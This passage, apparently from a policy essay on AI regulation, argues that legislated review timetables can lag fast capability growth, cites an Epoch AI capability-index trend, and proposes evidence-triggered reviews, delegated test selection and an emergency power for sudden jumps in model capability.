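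Timetables can also fall behind the technology. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as it had in the two years before. If a legislature had set its review dates by the earlier trend, the reviews would have come too late. Tying each step to evidence means legislators don't have to guess the pace of progress years ahead. A regulator could call an early review whenever the leading models came close to the top score on a test.

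Even so, the process would be slow. Khan notes that an American agency has to invite comments and give reasons before it changes binding requirements. Letting a testing body choose the tasks, within limits set by rule, would save some of that time. But this delegation would not help with a sudden jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on AISI's hardest network. The government would need an emergency power for such a jump, one it could use before the next stage was ready.
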